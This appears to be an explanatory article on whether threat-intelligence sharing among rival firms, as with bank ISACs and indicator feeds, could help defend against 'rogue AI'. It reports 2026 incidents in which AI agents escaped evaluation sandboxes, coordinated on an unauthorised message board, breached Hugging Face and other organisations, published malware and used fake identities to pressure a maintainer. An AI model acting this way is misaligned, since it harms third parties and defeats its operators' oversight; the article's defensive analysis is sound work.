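# Cyber threat intelligence sharing among competing firms as a model for defense against rogue AI

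## Threat intelligence and the case for pooling knowledge of rogue AI

In cyber threat intelligence sharing, organisations that defend computer networks tell each other what they have learned about their attackers. Many of these organisations are direct competitors. Banks exchange warnings with other banks, and technology companies with other technology companies. Security staff share some of this intelligence informally, and some goes through sharing centres, which are member organisations that collect and circulate it within an industry. In the United States, such a centre is usually called an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC.

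In 2025 the US government proposed an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) breached the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes this breach and several similar episodes. Rival AI developers now have to decide, as banks did long ago, whether to tell each other what they know about intruders, but in their case the intruder may be one of their own products.

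### How threat intelligence works

Threat intelligence is evidence about an attacker's identity, tools and methods, organised so that a defender can act on it. Suppose a bank finds malware on a clerk's computer and traces it to an email attachment. Its security staff compute the file's hash (a short string, calculated from the file's contents, that in practice no other file shares), note the internet address the program was sending data to, and find the entry it left in the computer's log. That afternoon they send all three to a rival bank. The rival doesn't have to analyse the malware. It loads the three items into its security software, and its mail filter discards the same email when it arrives the next day.

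Each of the three items is an indicator, an observable trace of an intrusion. Indicators are quick to use because software can match them without any understanding of the attack. They also go out of date quickly, because changing a single byte of a file gives it a new hash, and a newly rented server has a new address. A behaviour pattern lasts longer because it describes how the attacker works. In this case, the pattern might be an email that poses as a supplier's invoice, then a search of the computer for saved passwords, then a payment order just before the weekend. The thieves would have to redesign their operation to avoid matching it. Security staff call behaviour patterns "tactics, techniques and procedures", or TTPs. IT-ISAC, the sharing centre for information technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that nobody can defend against attackers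 at scale without sharing both TTPs and indicators.

Helping has a downside for the first bank, because its rival now knows that a clerk opened the attachment and that the bank's mail filter missed it. A firm's exposure cost is the loss it suffers because rivals learn about its defenses, failures or capabilities from its report.

### Rogue AI and the control incident

A rogue AI is an AI system that takes significant actions against the limits its operator set, when neither the operator nor an attacker directed it to. Unlike the bank's attacker, who was an outsider, a rogue AI is a system that the firm built or runs.

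This definition follows guidance published on 16 October 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Their term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so the prefix does not imply superhuman ability. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that define the scope of the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

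The definition covers "explicit or implicit" limits, so the operator need not have written a limit down. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article of October 2026, gives two examples. An operator may let a research agent inspect code but not contact its maintainers, or let a purchasing agent compare offers but not place an order. An agent that crosses either limit goes beyond its task, even though it uses a legitimate account and permitted tools. The incident need not involve hacking either. The agencies' examples, which the National Law Review lists, include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outside parties and operation of physical machinery.

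The key word is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor, in the agencies' phrase, "any adversarial source" directed the agent to act. This excludes two cases that can look the same from outside. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. In a backdoored model, an attacker has tampered with the system so that a secret trigger makes it behave as they wish. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed because a person with hostile aims chose them.

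US law already defines a cybersecurity incident as one in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the newer category, the AI system is the source, the National Law Review explains. NIST made a similar distinction in slides from May 2026, separating incidents with "AI as the object" of an attack from incidents with "AI as the subject". A prompt injection is an attack on an AI system, so it belongs in the older category, which has established routines. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may divide its main incident-response manual the same way, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

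This distinction changes what other firms would want to know about an incident. If an agent emails a customer file to an unknown address because of a hidden instruction on a web page, investigators can look for the page and its author, and other firms can block the page the same day. If nobody instructed the agent to send the file, the cause lies somewhere in its training, task or controls, and a warning is useful to other firms only to the extent that it describes that cause.

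In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of prompt injection and backdoored models a blind spot. He writes from the position of the victims, who suffer the same damage whoever prompted it. His firm sells security services to such companies, but the objection has force. The categories also overlap in practice. When a rogue agent breaks into a third party's systems, as happened to Hugging Face, the break-in is a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity incident for the victim. A developer may also need days of investigation to rule out a hidden instruction, so it would often have to send its first warning before anyone knew which kind of event it was.

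### Sharing, reporting and response

Telling a rival about an incident, reporting it to a regulator and stopping it are three different activities. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share safety information. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates the three activities because people often use their names interchangeably. The table applies the brief's distinctions to the bank.

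| | Timing | Direction | Purpose | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing, usually ahead of harm | Among firms, researchers and governments, all of whom give and receive | Collective learning and prevention | Staff send the malware's traces to the rival bank |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria, within a fixed period | From the firm to a designated authority | Awareness and oversight | The bank notifies its regulator |
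| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the case; the firm's own teams lead, with outside help where needed | Containment and repair | Staff disconnect and clean the clerk's computer |

Reporting usually rests on a legal duty, while sharing usually rests on trust, and the Forum's brief warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. If taking part in a sharing forum exposes a firm to new reporting duties, the firm has good reason to say less there. The brief therefore recommends keeping the channels separate, with mandatory reporting for events above a clear threshold of severity and voluntary sharing for near misses and other early signs. The Forum's members have an interest in a high threshold because a broad reporting law would bind them, but that interest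 does not invalidate the concern that firms would share less.

Neither reporting to a regulator nor sharing intelligence with competitors is enough to contain an incident. A regulator may lack the staff to act on a report, and the brief cautions against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the capacity to respond. Similarly, a list of hashes does not protect a rival bank that never loads them into its filter.

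The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean more than threat intelligence. The term covers general lessons and the results of a company's tests on its own models, as well as evidence about particular attackers. But the brief singles out cybersecurity as a field AI developers could learn from, because threat intelligence "is more mature" there.

### The argument in four premises

That suggestion contains an argument, which runs as follows:

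1. Rival firms have pooled knowledge of the attackers they have in common.
2. This pooling reduced the harm that those attackers did.
3. Firms can put knowledge of rogue AI into a form that other firms can use.
4. Firms would contribute that knowledge despite the exposure cost.

Therefore, pooling knowledge of rogue AI would reduce the harm that rogue AI does.

Premise 1 is true only if rival firms have both given information to one another and received it. Warnings from a government to companies, or from a security vendor to its customers, do not make it true.

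Premise 2 is about whether sharing intelligence makes firms safer. The relevant evidence would be that firms that shared or received intelligence had fewer successful intrusions, suffered smaller losses or caught attacks sooner than they would have otherwise. A sharing centre can have many members and send out millions of indicators without making any of those members safer.

Premise 3 is about the form that shared knowledge takes. The rival bank could use the hash without knowing anything about the first bank's computers. The equivalent for rogue AI would be something one developer learns from its own agent that another can look for in its logs or test for in its models, even though the two companies' models, training methods and tools differ. Eurasia Review proposes a standard record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the steps that contained it, and the effects.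 MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how existing guidance on sharing could cover technical evidence and the context of an AI incident.

Premise 4 concerns motive and matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. An honest account of how an agent escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment in which a developer tests it) describes the sandbox and reveals what an unreleased model can do. The premise leaves open why a firm would contribute anyway. The firm might expect useful warnings in return, the law might require it to contribute, or the channel might hide enough detail to make the disclosure acceptable.

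The first two premises describe cybersecurity and the last two describe AI, so the argument works by analogy. It also relies on the unstated assumption that one developer's rogue AI is of some concern to the others. That could be true because their systems are similar and fail in similar ways, or because an agent that escapes one company can attack another. Eurasia Review makes the related point that when a developer, an outside evaluator, a cloud provider and a customer all depend on the same agent, a failure that one of them discovers may matter to the rest.

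### Who has argued this way

Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) proposes "selective information sharing" as one way for careful AI companies to reduce the danger from AI itself. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined companies close to building very powerful AI, each afraid that if it slows down, a less careful rival will get there first. The careful companies would publish some things widely, such as techniques that make AI systems safer. They would show other things only to chosen recipients, such as demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous a system is. They would never release certain things, above all anything that would let a hacker run the system.

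Karnofsky would hold information back because news of an impressive capability could spur careless developers to race harder, or show them what to aim for. A bank's reason is exposure cost, which is a loss to the firm that reports. The same document can do both kinds of damage. He conceded that the lines between his categories may blur, since one finding can help to make a system safer and also help someone to build it. He did not expect market incentives to produce the right amount of sharing, and he noted that companies would have to consider antitrust law when designing any agreement to work together. He advised starting to practise early, with internal procedures for deciding what to release, and expecting clumsy first attempts. He does not cite the record of cybersecurity firms, so his post does not support premises 1 and 2.

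The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommends an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure such as power and banking. Cybersecurity Dive later reported progress on the plan but no timeline. A government that chooses this model presumably believes that ISACs work, and so accepts premises 1 and 2. IT-ISAC took the proposal as proof of "how successful the ISAC model has become". It also argued that a new centre is unnecessary, because AI is only one of an attacker's many tools and existing centres already cover it. As one of those centres, IT-ISAC has a stake in both claims.

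Its objection does show that the proposal addresses attackers who use AI and attackers who target it, for example by corrupting a model's training data. The passage on the AI-ISAC does not mention agents that act without instruction. A separate recommendation in the *2025 AI Action Plan* is for NIST to help prepare incident-response teams for failures of AI systems, and NIST presents the October 2026 guidance as progress on it. But that recommendation covers incident response rather than the information sharing that the AI-ISAC is meant for.

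Karnofsky wrote about rogue AI without drawing on the cybersecurity precedent, which the *2025 AI Action Plan* adopts but does not apply to rogue AI. Eurasia Review comes closer to connecting the two. It starts from routine cybersecurity practice, notes that an AI agent can cause an incident without an intruder, and calls for a common international record of such failures and near misses so that organisations and countries can compare them.

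## How word of the 2026 agent incidents reached other firms

In 2026, agents from four competing AI developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Each company has acknowledged at least one case. The earliest known break-in happened in January, but the public did not hear of any until 16 July, and no developer explained its part until 21 July. What each company knew in the meantime, and whom it told, helps show whether rival developers would gain from warning each other.

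Most of these cases arose during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer measures how well a model can hack. In a common format called capture the flag, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. To measure the model's full ability, the developer turns off some of the safeguards in its released products and relies on a sealed environment to keep the attack away from real targets. If the agent attacks a real company, nobody has told it to do so. Nobody may have explicitly forbidden it either, since Anthropic's prompts put no limit on where to look for the flag, but breaking an implicit limit is enough for a control incident.

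### When each company knew

Anthropic gives the dates of its own cases in two reports. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. A longer assessment followed on 9 September, and The Next Web covered it at the time in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The dates for the Google, Meta and Australian cases come from the press, mainly the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

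| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Published | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR |
| Three other Claude models attack three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July (Anthropic had still not reached one of them by 30 July) | 30 July | Anthropic, in a search that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
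| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | Not given | Not given | 18 September | Not given; Google confirmed it after a Wall Street Journal inquiry |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Not given | About 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister | Not given; OpenAI notified Australia |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
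| A Meta model breaches another company | Not given | Not given | Not given | 5 August | Not given; Meta confirmed a report by The Information |

"Not given" means none of the accounts named in this section states the date. The notification date for Australia is calculated from the TechRadar article by the Mitiga co-founder, which puts the notification 84 days after the breach.

He also counts roughly four months between the Gemini break-ins and Google's confirmation. Google may have known for most of that time and kept quiet, or it may not have known, in which case a sharing arrangement could not have helped. In Anthropic's January case, for example, seven months passed before anyone at the company noticed that its model had attacked real systems.

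Late notice can also leave victims without evidence. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the TechRadar article, so a firm that hears of a break-in after four months may have no logs of it left to examine. Australia got notice roughly six days before the 90 days ran out. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long, although the portal held only aggregate data on health spending and the government said nobody's personal information was accessed.

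### The Hugging Face breach

Accounts of the July breach give different dates, mostly because they count from different events, but they agree about the break-in itself. When Fortune (2026) wrote about the incident on 24 July, neither company had disclosed exactly when it happened. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* later dated the attack to 8 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's production systems (the ones that run its live service) between 11 and 13 July. METR concentrates on 7 to 13 July because the test runs began on the 7th, but it also dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to the 11th. Hugging Face's forensic record, as the blogger Dubach summarises it, begins with an action on 9 July, shows the agents entering production on 11 July, and ends when the company cut off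 their access on 13 July.

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading agents' transcripts and messages. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI is therefore the only source for most of the dates on which it noticed something.

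Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in and that it did not know which model the agents used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face. Staff investigating the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. It also recognised the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the files had been. OpenAI thus discovered that it was the attacker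 by reporting a problem to its victim, which the programmer Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail of the incident in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

A handful of ordinary indicators, the same sort of data that banks send each other, connected the two investigations. Each firm held half of the evidence and could not interpret it alone. Hugging Face's post of 16 July contained no indicators that readers could check against their own logs. If Hugging Face already had the server name by then, publishing it could have helped OpenAI make the connection up to four days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and stopping the evaluations earlier might have prevented that.

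OpenAI also had its own warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had gained internet access they were not supposed to have. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, a second alert led them to a more serious compromise, and they took the affected service offline. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication at that point, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, describing a company that missed several warning signs and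 failed to act on them.

This history weakens the case that warnings between firms would have prevented the breach, since a rival's warning would have gone to an organisation that was already underrating its own alerts. It also shows how much reporting depends on an established route. OpenAI reported the flaw in the shared service's software to the vendor on 6 July, a day after finding the damage, because security teams routinely do this. Fifteen days later it told the public that its agents had left a test environment and attacked another company.

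### What outsiders found

People outside the developers uncovered several other cases. Journalists at The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported on cases at Meta and Google before the companies had announced anything. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Reuters drew on six independent investigators to identify ten websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages for each other, in addition to a German wiki that was already known. The agents' activity on these sites, which included a high-school teacher's chemistry pages and the personal sites of Polish technology workers, was closer to spam than to hacking.

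Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported on 25 September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. Three days later it told the Canadian government about failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada, dating from 28 May and 9 June. Its researchers wrote of the Canadian case, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI" (ABC News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026), although the tactics resembled activity they had linked to the company before.

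That caution reflects a limit on what outsiders can establish. They can see traces on public websites and sometimes recognise a pattern, but the developer holds the transcripts that would show whose agent it was and what it had been told to do. Developers have the transcripts but still have to identify the organisations affected. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to Tom's Guide, and expected to find more. Developers also cannot rely on those organisations to report a problem. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed an intrusion. In a smaller case on 18 July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was filtered out as spam. According to TechRadar, the submission went undetected for 72 days.

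Public totals are unreliable. The TechRadar author counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that the four developers disclosed between July and October. About half involved actions that reached an outside party. He thinks the true number is above 80, based on his own tally of lab reports and documented instances. OpenAI told ITPro that AI companies have no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour, and says it is writing a framework. Without a shared standard, one company's total may be higher than another's only because it searched harder or set a lower bar for what to report.

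### What Anthropic did with OpenAI's disclosure

The best evidence that one developer's disclosure can help another comes from the nine days after 21 July. On that day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic says it responded by reviewing its own evaluations, starting on 23 July, for any sign that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs.

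In the most damaging of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of its fictional target and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic informed the affected organisations on 27 July and gave the package registry's operators the relevant indicators.

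The warning worked even though the two companies' failures had different causes. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, while Claude had found a connection that someone had left open by mistake. A list of file hashes from OpenAI would have matched nothing in Anthropic's logs, but the announcement gave Anthropic a reason to check its own records for any agent that had been online when it should not have been. This supports premise 3 of the argument for sharing, that knowledge about rogue AI can take a form that other firms can use, though a prompt to check records is much less specific than an indicator such as a file hash.

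OpenAI's announcement could also be useful without being right about everything. It described the agents as trying to steal test solutions from Hugging Face, but METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Anthropic later revised its own account. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developer intends), on the grounds that Claude believed the targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that claim in September, after further experiments indicated that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs because it wanted to disclose quickly. Another developer that read only the July version might have fixed its network settings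 without changing its training.

The AI agents Anthropic used for the search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they included the January incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to abandon it, but could not because of a fault in the test software. It then broke into a third party's machine and continued until its computing allowance ran out. Anthropic responded by widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Preparing for outside review, as well as OpenAI's announcement, therefore helped bring the fourth incident to light.

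The episode is limited evidence for sharing among rivals. It is a single case, and the account of what prompted the search is Anthropic's own. OpenAI's disclosure was also public, made under pressure from a victim that had already come forward, and it was widely reported. The case therefore cannot show how Anthropic would have treated a confidential note from a competitor about a less dramatic event. Once somebody ordered the search, though, it took only two days to find the first three incidents, which dated back as far as April.

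### One evaluator, four developers

Anthropic ran all four of its evaluations in environments built by Irregular, a startup that tests AI models for several leading developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during testing with Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular also listed Google as a customer. On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini's break-ins in May happened during a test that Irregular was running.

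The Hugging Face breach does not belong on this list because it began in OpenAI's own research environment. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records OpenAI's later statement that its incidents with Irregular were separate. No published account connects the Medicare case with Irregular either. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's later review found that the model had created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware.

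Four competitors shared one supplier, Irregular, and apparently one recurring fault. Irregular described the Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI cases to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said that there were "no current open issues". It would not clarify whether that ruled out undisclosed incidents. Irregular published its "key findings" in mid-August, but The Record found nothing new in them and no total number of incidents. Google's case emerged a month later, after Irregular had described the shared fault, so that description does not establish whether Gemini got online in the same way. Google has attributed the case only to a configuration problem.

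### Would a warning in May have helped?

If Google had noticed in May what Gemini had done and had told Irregular and the other developers, the summer's later break-ins might have been prevented. Irregular could have fixed its environments, and its other customers could have searched their transcripts, as Anthropic did in July. The published record does not establish whether any of this would have happened.

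Information sharing assumes, first, that somebody knows about the problem. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular was aware of the misconfiguration until late July. If so, Irregular had not learned of it from Google's test in May. Either Google had not noticed, in which case the monitoring failed and there was nothing to share, or it had noticed and not passed the news on. Passing it on would have meant reporting a failure of its own model, which firms have reasons to avoid.

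A warning in May would have come too late to prevent Anthropic's January and April incidents. It might have stopped several other break-ins or none, because Anthropic does not date the rest of its incidents and the press accounts give no dates for the Meta case or for OpenAI's cases with Irregular. It is more certain that the warning could have revealed past break-ins. A search at Anthropic in May might have found the April cases two months sooner, when the victims' logs were fresher.

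For the cases outside Irregular, the counterfactual also assumes that OpenAI would have given more weight to a rival's report than to its own alerts. An internal alert about odd network traffic is easy to dismiss, whereas news that a competitor's model had broken into three real companies would have given the staff who assessed the 27 June alert a reason to take it more seriously. But OpenAI might not have acted on a bulletin from Google, since one of its own teams had already seen agents with unauthorized internet access in late May, and the company restarted its evaluations on 7 July, two days after finding a serious compromise.

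The counterfactual is most plausible for the cases at Irregular, where the important message was a customer's report to its supplier. One report to Irregular and one fix could have protected all four developers, even if they had never spoken to each other. Sharing among the rivals would also have prompted the retrospective search, but Irregular could have done the same by telling its customers what had gone wrong.

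A better opportunity came before May. If the fault behind Anthropic's January incident was the one that recurred, someone who read that transcript in January could have prevented every later case at Irregular, including Google's. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

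## Indicators: what can be recorded and shared about a rogue agent

OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their indicators by hand in July 2026. Security teams usually use software for this, and subscribe to feeds that automatically deliver indicators from other organisations. These feeds could carry some facts about a rogue agent unchanged, but they are poorly suited to the facts most useful to a rival developer.

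### How a shared feed works

Analysts at the bank whose clerk opened a malicious invoice identify the attachment's hash and the internet address it contacted. Software then writes both in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that other organisations' programs can read. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to match, such as a file with a particular hash, and the date from which the pattern is valid. The bank can add an expiry date and a confidence rating. Other STIX entries can describe the malware, the group behind it and the group's methods, and links between entries can show which hash belongs to which program.

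Organisations usually share STIX data through TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), a set of rules for exchanging it over the web. The bank puts its indicators in a collection on a TAXII server, and subscribers' software checks the server at intervals for anything new. Many groups instead use MISP, a free program that began as the Malware Information Sharing Platform. A member with its own MISP server enters the incident as an "event", attaches the indicators and chooses who may see them, from its own staff to every connected organisation. The servers then copy the event to one another.

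A program at the rival bank loads the indicators into the mail filter, the firewall and the system that searches logs. The bank decides whether a match on each indicator should trigger a block or only alert an analyst. A block works immediately and without an analyst, but if the indicator is wrong, it cuts off legitimate traffic. The bank can also search its old logs for the indicators, which may show that the same thieves got in a month ago.

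### Why most indicators expire

*The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), by the security specialist David Bianco, ranks indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders detect and block them. Bianco published it shortly after the security company Mandiant released a report on a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese army. He noticed that defenders focused on the report's list of domain names and paid little attention to its data on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. The table runs from the bottom of his pyramid to the top.

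| Level | Example | What the attacker must do once defenders block it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The fingerprint of the fake invoice | Change a single bit of the file |
| Internet address | The server that receives stolen data | Switch to another server, with hardly a pause |
| Domain name | A web address registered for the fake supplier | Register a new one and wait up to a day or two for it to work everywhere |
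| Network and host traces | A stray space in the text with which a scanning tool identifies itself | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
| Tools | A password cracker | Find or build a replacement and learn to use it |
| Behaviour patterns | Reusing stolen login data to move between machines | Learn a new way of working, or give up |

The pyramid ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change, not by accuracy. Bianco considered hashes the most accurate indicators. Behaviour patterns are more likely to cause false alarms, since a bank's own technicians also log in to many machines in a row.

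The lower levels are even less useful against a rogue agent. An agent that writes a fresh script for each task leaves no file whose hash will turn up again, and its internet address may be that of the developer's test system. Tools also lose much of their value, because an agent that is good at programming might replace one in minutes, while human attackers may need weeks. The agent would have a reason to replace its tools if it could read the feed. Of all the levels, behaviour is the most likely to recur across incidents.

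### How much the feeds contain

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) tested how well ordinary feeds cover the threats they list, and found little overlap between feeds. The study collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. Its sources included public blocklists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of companies shared data. Of the addresses listed for scanning (probing the internet for vulnerable machines), 73% appeared in only one feed, as did 88% of those listed for password guessing and over 97% of those listed for the other kinds of threat. In the largest hash feed, which came from a ThreatExchange member, more than 99.99% of some 944,000 hashes appeared in no other feed.

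A firm learns much more from several feeds than from one if each covers a different part of the internet, but even the combined scanning feeds that Li and colleagues studied missed most scanners. They checked the feeds against a network telescope, a block of 16 million mostly unused addresses where nearly all the traffic is unsolicited. Over three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds combined listed fewer than 2% of them. The feeds listed only about 10% of the scanners that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Much scanning is harmless, so these figures don't show how well feeds cover skilled intruders.

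The feeds also contained errors. In 13 of the 47, more than 1% of the addresses could not have received traffic when the feed listed them, although some feeds may include such addresses on purpose. Other entries belonged to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A firm that blocked every listed address would have cut its staff off from those sites.

Feeds from leading vendors, which cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, had similar gaps. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two of these feeds, obtained through a paying customer. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average their feeds for those groups shared only 2.8% of internet addresses, 4.0% of domain names and 2.5% of file hashes. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second did so on average more than a month after the first, though this result rests on just 44 indicators.

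Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals, who worried more about wasting their analysts' time than about missing threats. One, who ran security operations at an internet provider, said that a paid source had "a negative value" because its alarms were mostly false. Another, at an oil and gas company, said that other companies in the sector often told them about threats before the paid vendors did. This supports sharing among competitors, but it is one person's impression. Neither study measured whether subscribers suffered fewer break-ins, so neither can establish premise 2, that pooling reduced harm.

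### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has run a free feed called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) since 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) operates it, and companies and public bodies can both contribute and receive indicators. A subscriber's software can collect the STIX indicators over TAXII. Filigran's *CISA AIS* explains how to do this with one widely used program.

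In September 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of participants in CISA's threat-sharing service had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Much of that drop occurred because one federal participant, which had been supplying about nine million indicators, stopped sharing them. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. An earlier review, covering 2019 and 2020, found that the information shared "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

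The inspector general reviewed the programme again a year later in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The number of participants dropped to 88 in 2023 and recovered to 105 in 2024. The number of indicators rose from about 1 million to more than 10 million, but one company supplied 89% of those in the collection open to all participants. AIS cost about $1 million a month. The participants the inspector general interviewed found AIS useful, but only ten of the 135 he approached responded, and none of the ten was a federal agency.

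The volume of a feed is a poor measure of its health. One member's arrival or departure changed these totals roughly tenfold, while most of the other participants had already left. Better alternatives may also partly explain the decline. CISA has argued that commercial products now meet most organisations' needs, and that security staff value context and precision over volume.

The future of AIS is uncertain. The law behind it, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share, lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). It now runs until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a House bill would extend the law through 2035 and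 require the government to maintain real-time sharing, but the Senate has not agreed to it. Before the first lapse, CISA said it would keep AIS online even if the law expired, and it plans to connect the service to a broader threat intelligence platform. It also committed to evaluating the costs and benefits of AIS by June 2026 in case Congress let the law expire.

### What to record about a rogue agent

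A developer that discovers a control incident could record at least five kinds of information. The value of this information depends on who receives it, as the incidents of 2026 illustrate.

| Record | Example from 2026 | Who could use it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and credentials | Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored | The company that issued them | Cancel them and search its logs for their use |
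| Traces on outside sites | The malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 published | Site owners, software registries and anyone who installed the package | Remove it and look for the same trace elsewhere |
| Model identity | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Customers and evaluators who run the same version | Suspend it or restrict its permissions |
| Task context | A test whose fictional target had the same domain name as a real company | Other developers and the firms that build their tests | Check their own tests for the same fault |
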